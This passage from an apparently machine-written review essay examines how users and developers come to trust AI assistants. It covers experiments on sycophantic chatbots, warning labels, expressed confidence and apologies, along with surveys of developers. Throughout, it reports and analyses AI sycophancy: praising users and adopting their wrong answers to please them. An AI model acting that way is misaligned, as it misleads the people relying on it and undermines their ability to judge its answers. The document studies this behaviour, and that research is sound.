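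The evidence on trust is indirect. People who found the chatbot more authentic tended to trust it more, so Sun and Wang estimated how much of the effect on authenticity carried over to trust. For the belief that the chatbot was competent and reliable, the estimate was small, at 0.16 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.37). It also depends on a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot but could not control whether they found it authentic. Someone who already trusts a chatbot may rate it as more authentic for that reason.

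Praise also made the chatbot seem more sociable, and people who found it sociable tended to trust it more. Adopting the user's opinion made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. The same flattering reply can therefore raise trust in one way and lower it in another, and small changes in wording could determine which effect is stronger.

Participants' comments suggest this happens because agreement is easier to mistake for a judgement on the merits when it comes without compliments. Of those who received both praise and agreement, 26 expressed scepticism, and one called the combination "VERY disingenuous". A participant whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone also noticed the agreement, but explained it by saying "I think I was making good points".

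Study 2a by Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern, though their paper gives it little attention. Half of the replies had a warm, human-like style and half a neutral, machine-like one. The effect of sycophancy on moral trust was 0.57 points smaller with the warm style. If the 0.61 in the table applies to the neutral style, as the much smaller overall difference of 6% suggests, sycophancy added almost nothing to moral trust when the reply was warm. (The 2025 version gives the reduction as 0.63, which leads to the same conclusion.) Both this result and Sun and Wang's only just reached statistical significance, and the style made no significant difference to performance trust. But the two results are similar even though they come from different subjects.

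If the pattern holds for code, telling an assistant not to write "Great idea" could backfire, because a plainer tone might make its false agreement more convincing.

### Less trust in the assistant that resists

Unlike most of these experiments, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary assistant for comparison. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. Another had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

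People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, rating them 3.73 and 4.26 out of 5 on average. The gap was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78) after adjusting for differences between participants. Participants were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version and found it less respectful. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings.

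The researchers also tested all four versions on factual questions in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. People gave lower ratings to the accuracy-first version, although it was the most reliable in this test.

However, the participants had no way of knowing that. Questions about the working week have no correct answer, so they saw the accuracy-first version disagree with them but saw none of its benefit. A programmer who objects to a correct fix, runs it anyway and sees it work might rate the same assistant quite differently.

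The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree. The adjusted gap with the ordinary version was larger for respect (0.78 points) than for trust, so people may have disliked how the assistant disagreed, not only that it did. Naveed and Fain say their experiment can't separate the two effects.

The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of test questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. That may explain why making it more agreeable gained nothing. An ordinary assistant is therefore not a neutral baseline in studies of trust.

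### Why the experiments disagree

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| Experiment | What the user brought | What the sycophantic assistant was compared with | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | A guess at a fact | Standard ChatGPT, which could correct the guess | Lower |
| Cheng and colleagues, study 3 | A conflict from their own life | A model that condemned their behaviour | Higher |
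| Sun and Wang | An opinion on driverless cars | A chatbot that gave both sides | Depended on tone, and only indirectly |
| Naveed and Fain | Opinions on public policy | An ordinary assistant | No significant difference |

Much of the conflict could come from differences in what the flattering assistant was compared with. It compares poorly with an assistant that answers a trivia question correctly, but well with one that tells users they behaved badly. Naveed and Fain's results fit this explanation, because users trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary assistant, while extra sycophancy made no clear difference. But no experiment has used several comparison assistants on both a factual task and a personal one, as a proper test would require.

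Another possible explanation is that flattery reduces trust only when people discover that the assistant was wrong. Carro tested this in part by showing half of the people in each group the correct answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic version, reported trust fell significantly in those who saw the answers (*p* = .0016) but not in those who didn't (*p* = .26). This doesn't establish that the two subgroups differed from each other, and each had only about 25 people. Their behaviour differed less. Sixteen of those who didn't see the answers followed the chatbot on every question, compared with 13 of those who did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

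Carro concludes the opposite, that people distrust sycophancy whether or not they can verify the answers, and cites the 15 people who called the chatbot unreliable without ever seeing a correct answer. Their comments show that some people can detect extreme agreement on their own, but the questionnaire results suggest that finding out the answers are wrong also affects trust.

If finding out about flattery does affect trust, flattery should reduce trust fastest where code fails visibly. A programmer who is told that `rows = rows.sort()` is correct Python will have reason to doubt the assistant as soon as they print `rows` and see `None`. If the assistant praises an insecure login function, the user may go on trusting it for years. Even a visible failure may not reduce trust if users blame themselves, as one student in Bo and colleagues' experiment did.

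People might also welcome agreement more when they hold the opinion themselves. Carro's participants were often guessing, and someone who guesses has little reason to be pleased when a chatbot agrees. But Cheng and colleagues found much the same effect on trust when people imagined being the person in a conflict (study 2a) as when they discussed a conflict of their own (study 3), so holding the opinion doesn't seem to be necessary. This is only a comparison between experiments, which also differed in format, one using a single written reply and the other a live chat.

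None of these studies tested the subject of conversation as an explanation by assigning some people to discuss facts and others to discuss personal matters with the same assistant. Programming involves both kinds of question. Whether a function exists is a matter of fact, but a programmer who asks for an opinion on a design they have spent a month on may want approval as much as someone describing a quarrel.

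Finally, Carro observed people's behavior, while the other three relied on self-reports. This can't be the whole explanation, because reported trust also fell in Carro's questionnaire. But the trust people report can differ from how much an assistant actually influences them, as the next experiment shows.

### Less trust, but the same influence

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to the same sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some people saw no banner above the chat. Others saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

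Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered performance trust by 0.11. They also made people slightly less willing to use the chatbot again. But the warnings did not make people significantly less convinced that they were in the right, or significantly more willing to repair the relationship.

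The warnings may still have had a small benefit. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The confidence intervals for people's belief that they were in the right include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, slightly above that threshold. The warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot more clearly than they changed its effect on them.

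Cheng and colleagues had found a similar split between trust and influence in study 2b. They told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that the identical reply came from a person. People trusted the supposed human more, by 0.56 points for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust, but the sycophantic replies influenced both groups equally.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. A warning may change what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it without changing how understood they feel, and in their data that feeling didn't change. People may also accept that flattery works on others but not on themselves. In programming, the comparable warning is the standard notice that an assistant can make mistakes. This notice could change developers' opinion of the assistant without changing how carefully they check code. The results on personal conflicts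 can't settle whether it changes their checking, because programmers can test code but can't rerun a quarrel to see who was right.

### Confident tone and expressed doubt

The direct evidence on how a confident or doubtful tone affects users comes from general and medical questions, not from programming.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, review several such experiments. In one, by Mayerhofer and colleagues, people who mainly used a chatbot to find information were more confident in their answers even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". In another, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how an AI system's expressions of doubt affected people answering medical questions. Participants who consulted other sources agreed less blindly with the AI and were more accurate.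 But although they could check the AI's answers, people with access to it consulted other sources less and were less accurate overall than people without it.

Yazan and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 199 people and six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and each participant saw three correct answers and three wrong ones. The chatbot was warm for half the participants and neutral for the rest. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited so that the researchers didn't have to rely on their memory.

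People who used the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. Sun and Wang's participants grew suspicious of a friendly chatbot, but that chatbot seemed less authentic when it also adopted the user's opinion, whereas the one in this experiment gave its own answer regardless of what the user thought. Friendliness may increase trust until it looks like an attempt to please.

Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person rather than the answer. Some checked every time because they assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never saw a need to. Prior trust in chatbots was one predictor of whether they checked. Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, right or wrong, so they had little reason to put in extra effort, whereas a developer who has to maintain the code has more at stake.

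If checking is a habit, a change of tone may do little for people who never check answers. People who always check need it only to decide where to look first. Expressed doubt would help most if it directed attention to the right place, which an assistant could do by highlighting the parts of the code where its confidence is lowest.

The benefit of highlighting depends on how well it matches the errors. Suppose a program has 100 lines, 10 of which are wrong, and the assistant highlights 20. If the highlighted lines include 8 of the wrong ones, a programmer who checks only those 20 will find 8 errors and miss 2. If the assistant highlights 20 lines at random, the programmer will find about 2 and miss about 8. Random highlighting may be worse than none, because it makes the other 80 lines look safe when they contain most of the errors.

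The highlighting changes where the programmer looks in both cases, but it improves the program only in the first. A test of such a display therefore has to count the errors that remain in the finished code, not just measure attention or ask programmers whether they liked it.

Current assistants would often highlight the wrong places, because their confidence is a poor guide to which code contains errors. Until that improves, programmers could also learn to ignore frequent hedges, as they do with a compiler warning that appears on every run.

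### Repeated errors and apologies

Evidence on how trust changes over a series of errors is thin, and little of it concerns programming. Carro summarises a study by Qian and Wexler (2024) in which 76 software engineers used Bard, then Google's chatbot, during a programming exam. The engineers relied on Bard more over time and showed signs of complacency, meaning they checked its work less than they should have. The effects varied with expertise, the type of question and how the researchers measured trust. These results suggest that experience with an imperfect assistant doesn't automatically make people more careful, even when they can run the code. Bard has long been out of date, so its error rate is a poor guide to those of current assistants.

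Carro, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) found that wrong answers with badly calibrated confidence severely reduced users' trust, which recovered very slowly. Their experiment was about AI confidence in general, not programming help.

Slow recovery can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose an assistant says it is 95% sure of every answer, and a user is trying to decide whether it is well calibrated or overconfident. If it is well calibrated, it will be wrong 5% of the time. If it is overconfident, suppose that it is wrong 40% of the time. A single wrong answer then multiplies the odds that it is overconfident by

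0.40/0.05 = 8

while a right answer multiplies them by only

0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63

It takes five right answers in a row to cancel one wrong one, because 8 × 0.63⁴ is about 1.3, which is still above 1, while 8 × 0.63⁵ is about 0.8.

A wrong answer damages trust much less when the assistant has honestly expressed doubt. Suppose the assistant said it was 60% sure, and that an overconfident assistant is right only 40% of the time when it says this. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is overconfident by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, compared with 8 for the more confident answer. An assistant that admits doubt can be wrong fairly often without losing credibility, provided that it is wrong about as often as its stated confidence implies.

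The first time `merge_duplicates` failed, the programmer learned that the assistant could be wrong about Quillsheet. When the assistant recommended the same function again, with the error message still in the conversation, she learned that it hadn't made use of the error. The repetition gives her a reason to distrust its next attempt at this problem, but much less reason to distrust what it says about other libraries.

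People seem to limit their distrust to the chatbot that caused it. Most people who used Carro's sycophantic chatbot said they would continue to use language models. In that group, 38% said they would do so under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or other instructions, and another 20% cited good past experiences. They blamed the custom version or its instructions rather than chatbots in general. This makes sense in an experiment with an obviously strange chatbot, but it could lead a programmer to blame a bad prompt for a fault that will return in the next conversation.

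The Quillsheet assistant also apologised before repeating its mistake. None of the experiments here tested whether an apology from a programming assistant restores trust, or whether it still does so after the same fix has failed twice. In the closest evidence, which Yazan and colleagues cite, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that people were more forgiving of errors by chatbots that seemed more human. An apology may have a similar effect because apologising is something people do. If so, it could encourage the programmer to try a third fix that is no better than the first.

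An assistant would justify renewed trust by showing that its next attempt is different, for example by explaining why the function was missing or listing the functions that Quillsheet actually contains. An experiment could compare an apology alone, an explanation alone and both together, each followed by a good fix for some programmers and a bad one for others. It should measure whether programmers became better at telling good fixes from bad ones, because an apology that made them accept both kinds more readily would have repaired their trust without giving them any reason for it.

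## How does developers' trust change with experience?

Most of the experiments on tone and flattery lasted minutes, so they can't show how trust develops over months of work with an assistant. Surveys of developers cover longer periods, though less precisely. They also involve two kinds of experience, years of programming and time spent using AI, which may affect trust differently.

### The Stack Overflow surveys of 2023 to 2025

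Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its yearly survey since 2023. The 2025 survey was open from 29 May to 23 June and received 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Until 2025, the question about use was "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?", as quoted in Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Respondents also rated how much they trusted the accuracy of the tools' output, from high trust to high distrust.

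| | 2024, % | 2025, % |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76 | 84 |
| View AI tools favourably | 72 | 60 |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43 | 33 |
| Distrust it | 31 | 46 |
| Neither (the remainder) | 26 | 21 |

Stack Overflow (2025) gave the figures for use and distrust in a press release. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) gives the figures for trust. Tech.co's *Survey* gives those for favourability and adds that 77% viewed the tools favourably in 2023. The 84% includes 5.3% who only planned to start using AI. About 47% used it every day.

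Some reports of the same survey, including Stack Overflow's own blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), say that 29% of developers trust AI, down from 40%. The post doesn't say how it arrived at 29%, but these lower figures probably leave out people who trust AI "highly". About 3% of respondents did so in 2025, and subtracting them from 33% leaves 30%. Rounding could explain the remaining difference.

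The post also seems to have swapped two figures. It says 45% of respondents were frustrated by answers that are "almost right, but not quite" and 66% spent more time fixing such code. The Decoder reproduces the survey's chart of frustrations, which has 66% for almost-right answers and 45.2% for debugging. The press release also gives 45% for debugging, so 66% is very likely the correct figure for "almost right".

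The survey asked users why they would still ask another person for help if AI could do most coding tasks, and 75.3% said they would do so when they didn't trust an AI's answer. The press release says these users "don't trust AI answers", which could be misread as distrust of AI in general.

### Why trust may have fallen

Assistants generally got better at programming between the two surveys, so worse answers are an unlikely explanation. Developers may still have received more wrong answers because they asked more questions. If an assistant's error rate falls from 20% to 15% while a developer goes from asking 10 questions a week to 40, wrong answers rise from two a week to six. Developers may also have started giving AI harder work, where it fails more often.

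A fall in trust could also mean better judgement. A developer who used to accept invented functions and now checks that functions exist would report less trust and get better results. The survey can't identify such developers because it doesn't compare their trust with the accuracy of the answers they receive.

Each year's respondents are also different people, so the average can change even if nobody changes their mind. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. At those rates, a hypothetical survey split equally between India and Germany would show 39% trusting AI. If only a quarter of the next year's respondents were from India, the figure would drop to 30.5%. New users could similarly raise or lower the average.

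The respondents volunteered, and Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In 2025, 35% of them said they had visited the site after problems with AI answers. The survey may therefore over-represent people who have had such problems. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells access to knowledge that people have checked.

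### Years of programming

The most experienced programmers are among the most sceptical of AI output. TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* (2025) reports that only 2.5% of experienced developers in Stack Overflow's survey highly trusted it, and The Decoder reports that 20% highly distrusted it. But professionals were more likely than beginners to view AI tools favourably, at 61% against 53%, so developers can like a tool and still expect it to make mistakes.

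JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, asked 28,945 developers in 2026 how AI's solutions compared with their own. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report, *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 60% of those with one or two years' experience rated the AI's solutions as slightly or clearly better, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Experienced developers probably write better code than beginners, so the same assistant would compare less well with their own work even if they trusted AI just as much.

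### Surveys that point the other way

DORA, Google's research programme on software development, found that distrust fell over the same year. The share of respondents who trusted AI "a little" or "not at all" dropped from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while use rose from 76% to 90% (TechTarget, 2025).

TechTarget's figures also imply that trust in AI rose by about nine points between 2024 and 2025. It reports that 70% trusted AI at least "somewhat" in 2025, compared with 87.9% in 2024, but the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. The 87.9% must include people who trusted AI only "a little", because it and the 39.2% for 2024 add up to more than 100%. Without those people, the 2024 figure is about 61%.

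The wording partly explains why DORA's figures for trust are so much higher than Stack Overflow's. Global Finance's *Developers On AI* gives the top of DORA's scale for 2025, with 4% trusting AI "a great deal" and 20% "a lot". That leaves about 46% at "somewhat". A developer who finds AI useful but checks every line might choose "somewhat" in DORA's survey and "distrust" in Stack Overflow's. Wording alone can't explain why trust rose in one survey and fell in the other, though differences between the samples might. Google sells AI tools, so it has the opposite commercial interest to Stack Overflow.

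In a survey of programmers who use Solidity, a language for blockchain software, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. That level of distrust was close to Stack Overflow's in 2025.

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, which collected 30,903 valid responses between 23 June and 5 August, doesn't show whether trust kept falling. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. Both figures measure trust in specific situations, so they can't be compared with the 33% who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* describes "growing distrust in AI", but there are no earlier figures to compare with the trust figures it quotes. The survey question about use also changed, and now covers AI tools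 or agents "in your role at work".

JetBrains has comparable figures for two years on what developers would be willing to hand over to AI. They appear in a Japanese report, @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026).

| Task | Willing to leave it to AI, spring 2025, % | Summer 2026, % |
|---|---|---|
| Writing application code | 18 | 50 |
| Writing tests | 55 | 75 |
| Restructuring existing code | 38 | 60 |
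| Reviewing code, entirely by AI | 33 | 43 |

Developers also became more willing to let AI handle debugging, though 54% still weren't ready to hand it over in 2026, down from 76% a year earlier. These answers are about what people would let AI do, which is closer to reliance than to trust. A developer might let an agent write all the code because they intend to read it afterwards. The tools also changed a great deal that year, so the greater willingness may reflect better agents more than growing familiarity with them.

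### The same developers, six months apart

To find out whether individuals change, researchers have to question the same people more than once. Vella and Blincoe (2026) did this in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveying professional software engineers who were using AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible participants, the second had 101, and 95 people completed both.

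The 40% who dropped out did not differ noticeably from the others in traits such as experience, role or country. They may still have had different opinions of AI, since engineers who were disappointed with it had less reason to fill in a second questionnaire. Both questionnaires also excluded anyone who wasn't using an assistant, so the results apply only to people who kept using one. At the start, 41% of participants lived in New Zealand and 85% were men.

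Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether AI made them spend less or more time on each of six tasks. Vella and Blincoe compared the average rating for reviewing, testing and debugging with the average for designing, writing and restructuring code. The gap grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points in favour of checking (*p* = .006), although no single task's rating changed significantly. By April, 82% said they spent less time writing code.

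Their main concerns also changed. The share who named quality fell from 44% to 36%, while the share who named maintainability, or how easily people can change the code later, rose from 3% to 19%. Maintainability was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly. This worry plausibly comes later because people often don't discover that code is hard to change until they return to it after several months.

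The paper doesn't report ratings of trust, so the evidence on trust itself comes from written comments, which conflict. One participant recalled using the tools six months earlier "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another said that AI had increased the time spent asking whether code was correct, maintainable, secure or just a hallucination. The comments don't show how many people came to trust the tools more and how many came to trust them less.

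Several participants had become more careful after particular failures. One received a configuration template that was completely wrong and admitted being "overconfident in the output". Another gave up and read the documentation because the assistant kept naming methods that were no longer relevant, even after the participant told it which version to use. A third had learned to recognise when a model "has lost the thread of the problem" and to stop it.

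AI use can also reduce trust between colleagues. One engineer trusted developers who used AI heavily "much less to know what exactly their code is doing". Another would use a chatbot's answer only after finding support for it elsewhere, because a mistake could damage their reputation.

These changes are hard to attribute to experience alone. Over the six months, 82% of participants changed their combination of tools, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. Vella and Blincoe also didn't ask how long participants had been using AI before the study, so some may already have been past their early enthusiasm.

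### What experience doesn't correct

Developers soon notice when an assistant invents a function. It is much harder for them to tell whether the assistant saved any time, because they never see how long the same job would have taken without it.

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. According to Libnanews, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. Vella and Blincoe write that AI made the tasks take 19% longer, while the developers estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

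For every 100 minutes a task would have taken without AI, developers took 119 with it. Because they believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, they must have thought the work would otherwise have taken 119/0.8, or about 149 minutes. They therefore overestimated how long they would have needed without AI by about half, even though they knew the projects well.

The slowdown may not apply elsewhere. Vella and Blincoe point out that the sample was small and the tasks varied a lot. The tools are also now old. Libnanews also reports that three company trials, with 4,867 developers in total, found that those using GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The trial that found the slowdown does show that skilled people can finish real work with AI and still be wrong about whether it helped. Because it measured time, it doesn't show whether the developers misjudged the accuracy of the code.

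This casts some doubt on what Vella and Blincoe's participants said about their own productivity. In both questionnaires, 84% said that AI had improved it, and 77% of those who answered twice gave exactly the same rating. Vella and Blincoe did not measure output and make no claim about actual productivity, so the stable ratings could reflect either a real benefit or a mistaken impression that nothing had corrected.

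### Using an assistant without trusting it

Some developers both use AI and distrust it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 78.5% of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally and 46% distrusted the output. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24.5% of them did both.

This can be perfectly sensible when answers are easy to check. Suppose it takes *w* minutes to write a function by hand and *c* minutes to ask an assistant for it and test the result. The answer is right with probability *p*, and if it is wrong, the programmer writes the function by hand after all. Using the assistant takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*w* minutes on average, which is less than *w* when

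*p* > *c*/*w*

If a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand and 6 to request and test, using the assistant saves time on average as long as it is right more than 20% of the time. If requesting and testing take 24 minutes, that threshold rises to 80%. The 2026 survey results fit this pattern, since far more people trusted AI when they could easily verify its work than when the decision was important.

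A wrong answer may also have some value, which would lower the required accuracy further. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants said that a "wrong-but-close answer" could suggest what to search for next.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every error. Suppose the assistant is right half the time and the function takes 30 minutes to write or 6 to request and test. Using the assistant then takes 21 minutes on average, a saving of 9. Now suppose that the test misses one wrong answer in ten, and that each missed error costs five hours to find and repair later. The average becomes

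6 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 300) = 34.5 minutes

Using the assistant now takes 4.5 minutes longer than writing the function by hand. The programmer may not notice for a long time, because they save time immediately but don't have to make the repair until much later.

The kind of misjudgement METR found would also make AI look worthwhile when it isn't. For example, a developer might think a function would take 45 minutes to write by hand when it would take 30. If requesting and testing the assistant's version takes 24 minutes, the developer will expect to save time as long as the assistant is right more than 53% of the time, but it actually has to be right more than 80% of the time.

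Developers can also limit the damage by choosing what to use AI for, and many seem to do so. The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents to the 2025 survey did not plan to use AI for deploying or monitoring software, and 69% did not plan to use it for project planning. Searching for answers was much more popular, at 54%. An overall figure for use therefore includes many people who don't use AI for the work where they trust it least.

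Some people use AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Marc Backes, a senior software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), finds coding with AI less fulfilling, and his manager isn't pushing him to do it, but he continues because "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind". He is one person, but 79% of developers in JetBrains' 2026 survey expected employers to require skill with AI tools.

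Distrust is useful only if it leads people to check, and often it doesn't. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). So at least 48% of respondents had some doubt about the code but didn't always check it, even if everyone who fully trusted it sometimes skipped checks.

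Sonar benefits from such a finding. Both answers are also strictly worded, since a developer with the slightest doubt doesn't "fully" trust the code, and one who leaves even a trivial change unchecked doesn't "always" check.

Observations of developers at work, which don't rely on a vendor's survey, show a similar gap. The engineers Bappy and colleagues observed left security out of their first prompts, and those Qian and Wexler observed grew complacent with Bard. A developer can therefore become more sceptical of AI in general while checking less of what it produces, and a survey that measures only trust would not detect the drop in checking.
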